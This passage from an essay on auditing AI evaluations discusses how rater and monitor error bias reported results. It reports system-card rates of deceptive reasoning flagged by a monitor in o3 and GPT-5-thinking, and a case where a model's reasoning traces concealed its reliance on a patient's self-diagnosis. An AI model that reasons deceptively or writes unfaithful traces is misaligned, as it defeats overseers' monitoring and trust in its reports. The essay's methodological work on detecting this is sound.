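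According to AEI, a US think tank, the same card reports deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of responses from o3, an older model, and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking. The monitor's flags were right 81% of the time, and it caught 84% of cases. If 4.8% and 2.1% are flag rates, we can roughly correct them for the monitor's errors. If the 81% applies to o3, the false alarm rate is about 1%, and the corrected rates are 4.6% for o3 and 1.4% for GPT-5-thinking. If it applies to GPT-5-thinking, the corrected rates are 5.3% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5-thinking. The newer model's rate is lower either way, provided that the monitor works equally well on both.

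That condition may not hold. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations caused false reports of fabricated facts, perhaps more for one model than for another. The card also describes a test with medical questions. Staff read reasoning traces in which the model treated a patient's self-diagnosis warily and didn't visibly cite it as evidence, but across many answers the model was more likely to choose that diagnosis. The staff concluded that the model's reasoning had become less faithful, which they could not have learned from the traces alone.

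These cards provide less than researchers recommend. For subjective labels, Dubois and colleagues recommend agreement statistics and several raters who see neither the AI reviewer's output nor the result the researchers expect. In their worked example, one researcher labeled whether models had refused a task, a judgment they considered fairly objective. After seeing the results, they refined a definition and compared the revised AI reviewer with the same labels. Kirgis and colleagues recommend using a fresh set of labels for such a comparison, because a rubric can overfit the examples used to develop it.

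Human checks can change a result substantially. Kirgis and colleagues used AI reviewers to look for faulty tasks in a customer-service test, then checked each question by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Official guidance covers human raters in much less detail. The International Network wants evaluators to validate AI graders against human judgments on a representative sample, but it mostly takes those judgments as the standard. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice of merging several people's ratings into a single "gold" label. The merged label doesn't show whether the raters were unanimous or only a narrow majority agreed.

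### What an audit must disclose

Ratings can count as evidence only if a reader can work out what they measured and how wrong they might be. An audit should disclose:

1. The conclusion the ratings are meant to support, the exact question put to raters, and the pass mark with its justification. The auditor should fix all of these before collecting any ratings.
2. Where the explanations came from, how the auditor selected them, which ones the auditor excluded, and any weights used to match real use.
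3. What raters saw, including whether a reasoning trace was complete or a summary, and whether they had an answer key, sources or AI help.
4. How many raters took part, what they knew about the subject, who paid them, how they qualified, and how many ratings each one gave. If the auditor removed anyone, the audit should give the reason and the result with that person included.
5. The individual ratings, with anonymous rater labels and from before any discussion, or at least the variance components.
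6. The hit and false alarm rates, the number of sound and misleading explanations behind them, where the errors came from, and who confirmed them. Some of the errors should come from the system under audit.
7. The effect of polished writing on the scores, compared with the effect of correct reasoning.
8. For any claim about faithfulness, the test that compared the explanations with the model's actual behaviour.
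9. The raw and corrected failure rates, with intervals that include differences between raters and uncertainty about detection.
10. Every serious failure that raters found, or the highest rate consistent with finding none.
11. The anchor results, and any change in raters, forms or AI tools since the previous round.
12. The version and instructions of any AI rater, and how people checked the explanations it didn't flag.
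13. Every other version of the system, panel or form that the developer or auditor tried, including the ones that gave worse results.
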